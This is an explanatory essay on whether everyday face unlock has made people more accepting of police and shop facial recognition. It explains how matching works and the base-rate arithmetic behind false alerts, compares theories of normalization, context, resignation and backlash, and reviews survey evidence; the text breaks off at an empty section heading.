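# Normalization or Backlash: Public Response to Mass Facial Recognition

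## What separates unlocking a phone with your face from being scanned in a crowd?

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Phone makers use it to let owners unlock their handsets, border agencies to check travelers against their passports, police to find suspects, and some shops to spot people they believe have stolen from them. Hundreds of millions of people now unlock a phone with their face, and many of them also walk past cameras that compare their face with a list of wanted people. Whether the daily habit has made people readier to accept public scanning is a question about attitudes and politics, but the answer also depends on how the software compares faces in each case, who keeps the data and what happens after an error.

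### How software compares two faces

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology describes facial recognition in three steps. First, a camera captures an image and software locates the face in it. The software then extracts the face's features and turns them into a string of numbers called a template. Finally, it compares that template with one or more stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score.

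Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software ignores any score below it. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, where the software matches a face to the wrong person, while raising it produces more false negatives, where the software misses someone it should have found. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, psychologists who study attitudes to the technology, explain on the University of Reading's research site that many people wrongly think the software stores a picture of their face. The software does compare only numbers, but police databases also hold the photographs.

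### One face or many

One-to-one verification checks whether a face matches a single stored face. One-to-many identification searches for a face in a database or list of many people.

Face unlock is verification. It reached the mass market in late 2017 with the iPhone X, which Apple's press release *The future is here* (2017) said would go on sale on 3 November with Face ID. Some Android phones already had a version that used only the selfie camera, which a printed photograph could easily fool, according to BGR's *Apple Finally Answers All Your Questions About How Face ID Works*. Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and reads them to build a depth map. A protected part of the phone's chip converts the result into a mathematical representation and compares it with the one the owner enrolled, as Apple explains. The data never leaves the device, and the phone discards the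 images. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at less than one in a million.

The phone's owner holds the face data and decides whether to switch face unlock on. The usual mistake also does little harm. If the phone fails to recognize its owner, they can try again or type a passcode.

Police use live facial recognition in places such as shopping streets to identify people by comparing passers-by in real time with a watchlist of faces. In Britain the police choose who goes on the watchlist, within categories set by national guidance, such as wanted people, suspects, and missing or vulnerable people. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who does not match, and police destroy the watchlist after each operation. Officers put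 up signs, but passers-by do not enroll, and the software scans everyone who walks through the camera's view. When it raises an alert, an officer decides whether to stop the person, so a false alert can lead to police questioning an innocent passer-by.

Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves (2022), in *The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work*, point to another difference in what people can do about an error. They recorded 78 hours of video at the check-in kiosks of three Chinese hotels, where a machine told guests to close their eyes, shake their heads and open their mouths while it checked their faces. Guests could see when recognition failed and adjust until it worked. People can't correct a false match this way when a hidden system scans them.

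Like face unlock, the hotel kiosk did one-to-one verification, but it checked guests against an existing identity database that they did not control. Greiffenhagen and his co-authors also note that a "voluntary" face check can still be coercive if there is no other way to get the service. So the type of comparison, who holds the data and the freedom to refuse are separate things. Face unlock differs from a police camera on all three, so when people like the phone and dislike the camera, it is hard to tell which difference they are reacting to.

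### The main uses

Automated border gates use a technique similar to a phone's face unlock. They compare the traveler's face with the photograph in their passport, and the traveler knows it is happening. But a government runs the gate, and a traveler whose face doesn't match is delayed and has to speak with a border officer.

Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to search a database for a face from a recording, which may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media. British police run about 25,000 such searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to an official *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national system. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any likely match to an investigator, who is supposed to treat it as intelligence and look for corroboration before acting.

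Police sometimes give facial recognition results too much weight. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales warned that some investigators did not know the results were not evidence, according to a Guardian story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a search result. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in Florida after police treated a list of candidate faces as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. Wrongful arrest is the most serious kind of mistake, and it can happen to someone who was nowhere near the camera.

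Live scanning is newer and growing fast. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales had used it by March 2026, mostly from vans. The Metropolitan Police also ran fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The British government has invested £11 million to triple the number of vans. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, later set out plans for a specific law on police use and a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules.

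Officers in South Wales and Gwent also use a phone app to photograph a person they have already stopped and search for the face among people of interest. This is one-to-many identification, but officers do it in person, with one person at a time.

Stores use facial recognition much as the police vans do. Their cameras compare shoppers with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters, and a wrong match can get an innocent customer thrown out. The British government plans a separate legal code for such private uses.

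### Why scale matters

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. If the system catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it raises 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 15% of the alerts point to the right person, even though the system is "99.9% accurate" for people who are not on the list, because those people far outnumber the people who are.

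The 0.1% rate is a realistic benchmark, since the College of Policing, the professional body for British police, suggests in its guidance that a live system should wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in most operations. In this example, a system that only just met that standard would send officers to the wrong person more than five times out of six.

Tested systems do better than that. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software on video of 401 recruits from acting agencies and the police cadets, recorded as they walked repeatedly through the camera zone during real police deployments. At a setting that some forces have used, the software recognized them 89% of the time. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about 1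 in 5,700 people who were not on it, and with 1,800 faces, about 1 in 57,000. A list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts because each added face is another chance of a resemblance. In the crowd of 100,000, there would be roughly 18 false alerts with the long list and two with the short one.

An error rate that is low enough for unlocking a phone would be too high for scanning a crowd. The US standards institute tests one-to-one software at a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That is low enough for a phone, which makes one comparison per attempt, but a camera with an 18,000-face watchlist makes 18,000 comparisons for every passer-by. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match per person rises to about 1.8%, or some 1,800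 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. To reduce that chance to 1 in 5,700, the software needs a false match rate per comparison of around one in 100 million.

Results from the street are better still. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live deployment from 6 January to 16 October. Its entries total about 295 deployments and an estimated 4.6 million faces, as many as all the forces in England and Wales scanned in the whole of 2024. Watchlists mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 faces. The system raised about 2,900 alerts, of which the force confirmed 17 as false. That is 0.6% of alerts, or about one false alert for every 270,000 faces. The force logged about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, nearly 98% of alerts would have been right. The log cannot show how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert,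 which only a test with known participants, like the laboratory's, can measure.

A low false-alert rate does not guarantee useful alerts, however. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. That is a false-alert rate of about 0.0003%, the same rate POST gives for the Metropolitan Police in 2024–25, when 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were correct. The rates match even though the Metropolitan Police's cameras on London's streets picked out many wanted people and the station cameras picked out none. Both sides of the argument can therefore quote accurate figures, and readers need to know whether a percentage refers to faces or to alerts.

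Averages also don't show which groups the errors affect most. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of ten false alerts in one year of the Metropolitan Police's live scanning involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is fair, but ten cases are also too few to rule out a bias. The threshold setting matters a great deal. In the laboratory's test, differences between ethnic and gender groups were not significant at a threshold of 55, but at 50 they were, and the worst-affected group exceeded the 1 in 1,000 guideline.

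The evidence of bias is stronger for retrospective searches. Tom Quinn of the technology news site Digit reported that, in laboratory tests, the national police system produced false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Home Office says the disparity arises in a limited set of circumstances, and it has bought a replacement algorithm. Essex Police paused its live cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Any claim that facial recognition is accurate or biased needs to be tied to a specific product, threshold and use.

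### What people do, say and put up with

*Exposure* here means contact with the technology, either by using it oneself or by being scanned. These are very different experiences, so it matters which one a study measured. *Acceptance* is a stated view that a particular use is tolerable or good. For example, someone can accept facial recognition in a police search for a murder suspect but reject it at a supermarket door.

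*Normalization* is a rise in acceptance, or a fall in objection, caused by the technology becoming routine. High acceptance alone does not demonstrate it, since people may have approved from the start. Rising acceptance alone is also insufficient, since a crime wave or a change of government could also cause it. *Spillover* is the narrower claim that using face unlock makes people more accepting of surveillance by police or shops. There are reasons both to expect and to doubt it.

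*Resignation* means going along with a practice one dislikes because refusing seems useless or burdensome. From the outside it looks like contentment, since resigned and contented shoppers enter the same store. *Backlash* is organized opposition that leads to cancellations, lawsuits, bans or lost votes, not just unfavorable poll answers. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever side they take.

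No single poll number can summarize public opinion on all of these uses of facial recognition. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, which Ritchie and Gray describe in the University of Reading article, almost 80% were comfortable with police using the technology to search for people on watchlists. Only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly, and only around 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it is used. People can therefore cite the same survey as evidence of broad consent or of unease, depending on whether they quote the 80% or the 55%.

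Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% of the public favored police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Those figures don't show whether the 64% would notice if the cameras disappeared, or how many of them would rather not walk past one. A small opposition can still change policy. In 2020 a single claimant, Ed Bridges, persuaded the Court of Appeal that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two of its live scanning pilots, and police forces across the country had to change their rules.

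## Why might face unlock change views of surveillance, and why might it not?

Scholars disagree about how much the differences between a phone's face unlock and a police camera matter to the public. Some expect the phone habit to make people less resistant to the cameras, while others expect people to keep judging each use separately. Surveillance may also spread without people coming to like it, or its spread may provoke opposition.

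### Normalization

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, have made the best-known case that harmless uses of facial recognition lead to harmful ones. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they compared the technology to the Trojan horse, arguing that people would welcome it into their homes and onto their devices for its convenience and end up giving governments an ideal means of control.

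Critics think people stand to lose obscurity, the protection that comes from information being hard to find. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* points out that detectives who have only a security camera image of a suspect know how strong this protection can be. Putting a name to a stranger's face used to take so much work that hardly anyone tried. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even seemingly benign uses can start a slide toward mass surveillance, that American law speeds it up, and that only a ban can stop it.

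The two have since described this slide as a build-up of "privacy nicks". A nick exposes people slightly more but carries little risk of immediate harm. They contrast it with a "chop", such as the work of Clearview AI, an American company that copied about three billion photographs from the web and let police search them by face. When the press revealed this in January 2020, Facebook and Twitter sent the company letters demanding that it stop. Nicks rarely provoke such a response. For example, some summer camps use facial recognition to find children in the photographs they send to parents. The risk is small, but parents who are used to it at camp may see no reason to object when a school proposes it.

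Hartzog and Selinger also count Face ID as a nick, although they think it was barely an intrusion when it came out, because the encrypted data stays on the phone and nobody gets a database to search. They are concerned because Apple then made Face ID standard on later iPhones, and people grew used to having their faces scanned every day. They accept that one-to-one verification differs from one-to-many identification, but suggest that getting used to verification might make people more willing to embrace identification.

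One reason face unlock might change views of surveillance is familiarity. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some of them once and others up to 25 times. People rated the ones they had seen more often more favorably, although they had learned nothing new about them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe also found in experiments that making something more common led people to see it as more normal, and people tend to feel better about things they consider normal.

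These findings apply better to surveillance cameras than to phones. Zajonc's participants came to like the things they had seen, and phone owners mostly see a lock screen opening, so mere exposure, if it applies, should make them like face unlock. It would make them like police cameras too only if they saw both as the same kind of thing. People who often walk past a camera van are more like Zajonc's participants. Familiarity may also make people stop noticing the cameras without approving of them more, in which case a poll would find less objection but no more enthusiasm.

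People can also change their views by learning the benefits, without any mental bias. Someone who expected facial recognition to be slow or sinister may find from daily use that it works and does them no harm. In a 2017 opinion piece for The Guardian, a privacy lawyer who researches the risks of face recognition admitted planning to buy the new iPhone, which would be quick and easy to use, while worrying about what would happen as people got used to it. In 2019, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, relied on this kind of learning when he attributed falling public worry to phones.

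People may draw the wrong lessons from face unlock. An owner whose phone always works learns little about the accuracy of a camera that searches a list of 18,000, but may generalize anyway. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, has asked whether Apple is using its comparatively good reputation for security to normalize biometrics (identification by bodily features), according to Biometric Update's *Are we normalizing ourselves into a capitalist surveillance state?* Strauß (2023), a researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, expects that as biometrics in general changes from a security tool into a convenience, people will get used to it and come under growing pressure to provide their own data.

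The third mechanism is rationalization, in which people talk themselves into liking what they already have. Laurin (2018, *Inaugurating Rationalization*) tested this in three field studies by surveying people just before and after a change took effect.

The first study concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, recruited residents through Facebook ads. Those who answered just after the ban began thought it less inconvenient, and less of a threat to people's freedom, than those who answered just before. The two groups were made up of different people, which could explain some of the gap.

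In the second study, Laurin surveyed the same 248 Ontario smokers twice about a new law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers who took the second survey after the law came in remembered smoking less in those places than they had originally reported. Those who took it just before the law came in reported about the same amount both times. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* suggests that the smokers adjusted their answers to make the law seem less burdensome.

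The third study surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in the week before his first inauguration in January 2017, and in the three days after it. Attitudes toward him improved once he was president, even among people who had wanted someone else or thought he performed badly on the day. The improvement seemed to come from the presidency feeling more real. It didn't seem to come from people finding him better than expected, because it appeared whether or not they said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

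Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy will overestimate the opposition it meets once it starts. If that holds for police cameras, a survey taken before a city installs them will overstate how hostile the public turns out to be. But she measured changes over days, so her results can't show whether the changes last for years.

Her studies also concern things people could not avoid. Face unlock is optional, so her results mainly predict that people will come to view the cameras in their own town more favorably, whatever phone they carry. Face unlock could still change views indirectly, because someone who dislikes face scanning but unlocks a phone with it all day can resolve the conflict by deciding that face scanning is fine. Hartzog and Selinger think people reason like this about staying on Facebook.

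Surveillance could also expand with little change in opinion. Once a city has paid for ordinary cameras, adding facial recognition software costs little, and opponents find it harder to argue against a cheap upgrade. Hartzog and Selinger take this argument from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. They add that American judges often ask whether surveillance violated a "reasonable expectation of privacy", a test from a 1967 Supreme Court case, so the law protects less privacy as people come to expect less.

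Hartzog and Selinger admit that the psychological part of their case is unproven. They say it is still unclear whether routine surveillance makes people approve of it, how common this is, and whether approval carries over from one setting to another. Researchers would have to follow people for years to find out, and Hartzog and Selinger think lawmakers who wait for the results may act too late. Their call for a ban therefore rests partly on precaution, so someone who doubts that phones change attitudes could still support it.

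Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, reject the usual defense of face unlock, that its users have agreed to it. They argue that people can't meaningfully consent to facial surveillance because its risks are too hard to see. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, while a change in what everyone considers normal affects people who never agreed.

### Context

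The theory of contextual integrity suggests the opposite. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why watching people in public can violate their privacy even though they have hidden nothing. Every social setting has norms about what information people share and where it may go. Patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, and expect the doctor not to pass them on. Privacy suffers when information moves in a way that breaks the norms of its setting.

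Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes any movement of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the rules for passing it on. With face unlock, the owner gives a scan of their own face to their own phone, on the understanding that it stays there. With a shop's watchlist, a camera scans a shopper's face and passes the scan to a retailer checking for thieves. Both involve a face scan, but the recipient, the purpose and the rules are different.

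Under contextual integrity, a practice that breaks norms can still be justified. Analysts first compare the new practice with the accepted norms of a similar setting. If it departs from them, they ask whether it serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting, well enough to justify the change. A supporter of the theory could therefore approve of a police facial recognition search for a missing child and still condemn a supermarket that scans every customer.

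On this view, people's opinions of facial recognition depend on who uses it and why, so it is a mistake to ask what they think of it in general. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, points out that people often name a technology such as biometrics as the threat, when the threat comes from particular systems that particular organizations use for particular ends. The Biometric Update article makes the same point with a car dealership, where some people who happily unlock their phones with a face or fingerprint would refuse an identical scan. Their refusal is consistent with using phone unlock, and ten more years of using it would give them no reason to change their minds.

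The weak point is that norms change. In 2012 the White House proposed that companies should respect the context in which people provide data. Google commented that new internet services rapidly change what consumers expect. Nissenbaum objects that if the companies' own practices define the context, whatever they do becomes the norm. She wants the standard to come from social domains such as health care or education, which existed before the companies did.

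This protects the theory as a guide to what is right, but it does not settle what people will come to expect. If shoppers who encounter face cameras everywhere start to see them as part of shopping, contextual integrity and normalization would predict the same thing. Philosophers have criticized the theory on similar grounds. Ibo van de Poel, in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity*, thinks its built-in conservatism can be a handicap when a technology has large social effects. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that it can't assess systems that severely disrupt the practices it relies on for comparison.

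Diamantis worries that the theory is too flexible. Two careful people can apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions, and he expects companies with good lawyers to benefit from this in court. The flexibility is also a problem for researchers, because anyone can explain a difference between two poll results afterwards by pointing to some difference in context. The theory can be tested only if its supporters say beforehand which features of the context should matter.

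### Resignation

People may also go along with surveillance they have never accepted. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. They consider it a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. For example, few people have time to read every privacy policy, and refusing one usually means losing the service, so people click "agree".

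Claims that the technology is inevitable encourage the same feeling. When the journalist Kashmir Hill suggested to David Scalzo, an early investor in Clearview, that the company's app would end anonymity, he replied, "You can't ban technology" (Reason, 2024). He conceded that the result might be a dystopian future. People who believe technology can't be banned have little reason to protest, whatever they think of the app.

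Hartzog and Selinger think that resignation and normalization often occur together, and that people who get used to being watched also give up on stopping it. But resigned people still want something different, and would presumably choose it if it were easy enough. A writer for The Nation (2025) described seeing the man ahead at an airport checkpoint decline the face scan. The officer simply checked his boarding pass, and seeing that refusing was possible and easy was apparently enough for the writer and a companion to decline too.

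Face unlock has no special role in Draper and Turow's account, and people choose it more freely than most uses of their data. It could still add to resignation through the misunderstanding that Ritchie and Gray describe, because someone who believes that Apple already has a picture of their face may see little point in hiding it from a shop. Using face unlock would then be associated with less resistance to shop cameras, but not with more approval of them.

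### Backlash

As police and shops use facial recognition more often, they make more mistakes, and some become news. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, lists at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters. Bad matches led its staff to confront innocent customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

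Stories like these make an abstract technology easy to picture, especially for people who know from their own phones what a face scan is. They also give campaigners a victim to name and give journalists and politicians a reason to return to the subject. In a May editorial, the Guardian (2026) called mistaken identities a political issue. Nissenbaum describes a long history of "cycles of revelation and protest" over privacy, in which people learn about a practice that has been going on legally for some time and demand that it stop.

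Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people tend to rationalize a limit on their freedom when it is certain to take effect, and to resist it when it might not. If this applies to cameras, people should be more likely to oppose a trial that the police might abandon than a permanent installation. Scalzo's claim that nobody can ban the technology would then be partly self-fulfilling, because people who believed it would be less likely to resist.

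Backlash can also spread to uses that had caused little alarm. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced it would shut down the system that recognized people in users' photographs. Hartzog and Selinger regard this as a side effect of the Clearview scandal. So views of surveillance may affect everyday products, as well as the other way around.

Outrage may not last, however. When Google launched Glass, a pair of camera-equipped spectacles, in 2013, the public reaction was so hostile that it seemed a victory for privacy. Yet about ten years later, new smart glasses from Meta and others reportedly met more excitement than alarm. People may therefore protest a technology at first and still accept it within a decade. Backlash also depends heavily on news coverage and organizing, because very few people will ever be wrongly arrested themselves.

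### What would tell the accounts apart

All four accounts could be partly true, and many findings fit more than one. Suppose a poll shows that people who use face unlock are more accepting of police cameras than people who don't. Normalization predicts this, but people who are already relaxed about facial recognition are more likely to turn on face unlock. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to question the same people before and after they start using face unlock, and compare them with people who never do.

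A general rise in acceptance could also have more than one cause. If it comes from phones, it should be larger among people who use face unlock. If people are rationalizing the cameras around them, it should be larger in places that have cameras, among users and non-users alike. Both would count as normalization, but only a rise caused by phone use would be spillover.

Behavior is most informative about people's views where refusing a scan is free, easy and well advertised, because many people then have no practical reason to accept a scan they dislike. Some will still accept it out of habit or to avoid drawing attention. Laws are harder to interpret, since a small, determined group can win a ban that most people never asked for.

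| | Normalization | Context | Resignation | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Face unlock users compared with non-users** | Users accept police and shop cameras more, and the gap opens after they start using face unlock | Little difference once age and trust in police are taken into account | Similar approval, but users may see less point in resisting | Little difference; news of harm moves both groups |
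| **Trend over time** | Acceptance rises, or objection fades, as use spreads | Views of each use stay stable unless its operator, purpose or rules change | People comply more while approval stays flat and feelings of powerlessness persist | Objection jumps after scandals and visible new deployments |
| **Behavior when refusal is possible** | Few refuse, and fewer each year | The same person uses face unlock and refuses a shop's scan | Many refuse once it is easy and they know they can | Refusal rises after well-publicized mistakes |
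| **Law** | Rules loosen as lawmakers and judges treat scanning as ordinary | Rules differ by use, with strict limits on some and none on phones | Little pressure for new rules, though people may welcome them | Lawsuits, bans and cancellations follow incidents |
| **Results that would count against it** | People's views of cameras do not change after they adopt face unlock or live with cameras for years | Adopting face unlock makes people more accepting of unrelated cameras, or people judge all operators alike | People say they are content, and still go along when refusing costs nothing | Use spreads and errors make headlines, but no organized opposition follows |

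## Do people who use face unlock accept police and shop cameras more?

Few researchers have asked the same people both how they use facial recognition and what they think of others using it on them. In the most direct test, people who often used the technology privately were more accepting of it in two of four countries, and even there the link may have little to do with cameras.

### The four-country survey

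*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US in August and September 2019. A survey firm recruited them through more than 100 mobile apps, which offered small rewards such as vouchers. Participants learned the topic only after opting in. The firm set quotas for age, gender and region, so the sample resembles internet users aged 18 to 65 in each country. The researchers excluded the 8% who had never heard of facial recognition, leaving 6,099 people.

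Respondents rated their general view of the use of facial recognition on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong acceptance. Their experience with the technology was measured in three ways. They picked the places where they had come across it, such as smartphones, streets, airports and shops, and reported how often they used it privately and how often they encountered it in public, on scales from never to every day.

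Kostka and her co-authors used ordered logit, a form of regression for ranked answers, to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of a more accepting answer when the other factors in the model are held constant. For example, Americans who thought facial recognition more reliable than other ways of identifying people had 2.7 times the odds of a more accepting answer than those who didn't. If half of the second group accepted the technology, about 73% of the first group would.

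| | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept facial recognition in general** | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| **Accept private use** | 71% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| **Accept government use** | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| **Frequent private use goes with** | Higher general acceptance | No clear link | No clear link | Higher general acceptance |
| **Experience of many kinds of use goes with** | No clear link | Higher general acceptance | No clear link | No clear link |
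| **Frequent public exposure goes with** | No clear link | Lower general acceptance | No clear link | No clear link |

The researchers describe the effect of private use in China and the US as strong. But they conclude that, overall, experience mattered less than people's beliefs about the technology, such as whether it improved security or threatened privacy. They had expected familiarity to matter more, and they note that their results contradict some earlier work.

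The researchers tested three measures of experience in each of four countries, and four of the 12 results were significant. They mark results as significant from the 10% level, so chance alone would produce about one. A clear link in the US and an unclear one in Britain also don't show that the two countries differ, because the British link could be nearly as large and just miss the threshold.

The bigger problem is that the survey asked about acceptance "in general". Someone who unlocks a phone by face every day and dislikes police cameras could reasonably answer "somewhat accept". The link with private use may therefore mean only that people approve of something they chose to use, not that their approval extends to other uses. The researchers also ran separate models for private and public use, but they put these in a supplement and based the article's conclusions on the general question.

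The comparison between countries gives little support for spillover. The US had the second-highest share of people who had come across facial recognition on smartphones (59%, behind China), yet Americans were the least accepting of government use. Four countries are too few to prove anything, and they differ in many other ways. But people do distinguish between uses. In the US, 52% accepted private use and 37% accepted government use, so at least 15% of respondents accepted private use but not government use.

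The survey has no direct question on shop cameras. The closest question was whether people would accept facial recognition run by private companies, and only 20% in the UK and 30% in the US would. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% of British respondents accepted personal use but not use by companies. Whether people who use face unlock are more relaxed about a supermarket's watchlist remains untested.

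That calculation for Britain depends on a doubtful number, because Kostka and her co-authors give British acceptance of private use as 50% in their results and 30% in their discussion. The higher figure is more plausible, because Britain ranks just behind the US and well ahead of Germany in the results. If 30% were correct, Britons would accept private use less than government use, and the share who accepted private use but not company control could be as low as 10%.

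The measure of public exposure is also flawed. About a fifth of German respondents reported seeing facial recognition in streets and railway stations, although only one station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it by then. The researchers think some people mistook ordinary video cameras for it. Frequent reported exposure in Germany may therefore partly reflect people's belief that they are being watched, and those people may have disliked the technology to begin with. Finding out how people respond where police do scan faces requires evidence from those places.

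### What the model includes and leaves out

The regression controls for people's views on whether facial recognition is convenient, efficient, secure and reliable. Using face unlock every day might shape these views. If it convinces people that the technology works, and that belief makes them accept cameras, the reported link with private use leaves out this influence and could therefore be smaller than the full effect.

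The 2021 model also has no measure of affinity for technology, and this omission probably biases the result in the opposite direction. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), a later article on public use alone, drew on an online survey and interviews in the same four countries. People were more willing to accept facial recognition in public if they trusted government institutions, thought the central government should manage the technology, or had an affinity for technology in general. Privacy concerns had the biggest influence in all four countries. People who like technology probably use face unlock more, so their enthusiasm may explain some of the link between private use and acceptance in China and the US.

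Some of the acceptance in these surveys may be resignation. Biometric Update quoted one of the German interviewees, who did not fear biometric surveillance because "the German government knows everything about me anyway". A survey would probably record that person as unworried.

The 2019 survey had a separate question about facial recognition in public, which Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020) analyzed in *Facial Recognition*. Among all respondents, including people who had never heard of the technology, 50% accepted public use in China, 39% in the UK, 37% in Germany and 35% in the US. Their model tested beliefs and worries but not phone use. People who thought facial recognition increased convenience were more accepting of it in public in China, the UK and the US, but less accepting in Germany.

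This hints that private benefits can affect views of public scanning, since convenience is the main benefit of face unlock on a phone. But only 20% of Britons and 30% of Americans thought that facial recognition increased convenience, far fewer than had encountered it on a phone. The people who saw it as convenient may simply have thought well of the technology in every respect.

### Does familiarity breed acceptance?

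Both articles from the 2019 survey cite an earlier study, Buckley and Nurse's *The Language of Biometrics* (2019), as evidence that people accept the biometrics they know best. Buckley and Nurse recruited their 282 respondents through Twitter, LinkedIn, Reddit and personal contacts. More than two-thirds had a degree and 27% worked in or studied computing, so the sample does not represent the wider public well.

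Respondents ranked five situations, including banking and airports, by how much security each needed, and chose which biometrics they would be comfortable using in each. Buckley and Nurse treated a person's choice for the top-ranked situation as the method that person considered most secure. Fingerprints were the most common choice. They were also the method that most people had heard of, and 146 respondents had knowingly used them. Buckley and Nurse concluded that exposure to a technology helps build support for it.

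Buckley and Nurse compared methods, though, not people who had used a method with people who hadn't. Even across methods, the link between use and perceived security is weak. Respondents also rated retina scans, iris scans and palm prints among the most secure, although no more than 38 people had knowingly used any one of them. Signatures, which 158 people had used, were not in that group. Buckley and Nurse suggest that films and television may explain the faith in retina scans and palm prints.

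The study is also unreliable on whom people trust with their data. Its table shows that more people were comfortable with a private company holding their data than a government department for all ten biometrics, including face data (91 people against 54). But Buckley and Nurse write that respondents were uniformly more comfortable with a government, and Kostka and colleagues repeat this. Someone may have swapped the table's column headings, but the article gives no way to tell.

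People can also become familiar with facial recognition by hearing about it, and this can make them more worried. *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies* (Mesch and Lam, 2025) used a Pew Research Center survey of 5,307 Americans to study what people expected from police use. Familiarity helped to explain both their hopes and their fears. In Pew's own report on the survey, *AI and Human Enhancement*, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use would be a good idea for society and 27% a bad one. The 21% who had heard a lot about it were more likely than others to call it a bad idea. People who follow the subject in the news have presumably read about wrongful arrests, which they would not learn about just by unlocking a phone.

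People who have used facial recognition for a purpose tend to accept it more for that purpose. Martin and Metzger (2025), in *What Determines the Acceptance of Digital Identity and Facial Recognition-Based Technologies?*, surveyed 651 people in eight European countries in 2023 about using it to log in to online services. Those who had used facial recognition before, and those who enjoyed new technology, were more willing to log in this way. Age, gender and education made little difference.

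Martin and Metzger did not ask about police or shop cameras. Their sample came from personal and professional networks, so 87% had attended university or were attending it. After watching a neutral video about a login app that used a selfie, 9% of respondents chose "surveillance" to describe it. Most people do not seem to associate face login with surveillance cameras, which makes it less obvious that liking one would lead to liking the other.

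### A survey that could give a better answer

The most useful data may already exist. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain in late 2022, using a random sample from a standing panel. Everyone answered questions about face unlock, including how much personal experience they had of it. Each person then answered the same questions about either border gates or police surveillance, so roughly 2,000 people gave their views on both face unlock and police surveillance.

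The institutes did not report how the two sets of answers were correlated. Their regressions tested whether experience of a technology predicted views of that technology. This is a weak test for police cameras, because only 12% of people reported any experience of them, and someone who walks past a camera may never know it.

The full dataset is public, so anyone could compare people who use face unlock with people who don't. About 2,000 people responded and some 60% had used it, which is enough to measure the gap in support for police cameras to within about five percentage points. The dataset also includes most of the variables needed to make the comparison fairer, such as age, education, interest in technology and confidence with computers. The comparison would still cover only one point in time, but it would measure support for police cameras rather than views of facial recognition in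 general.

### The age puzzle

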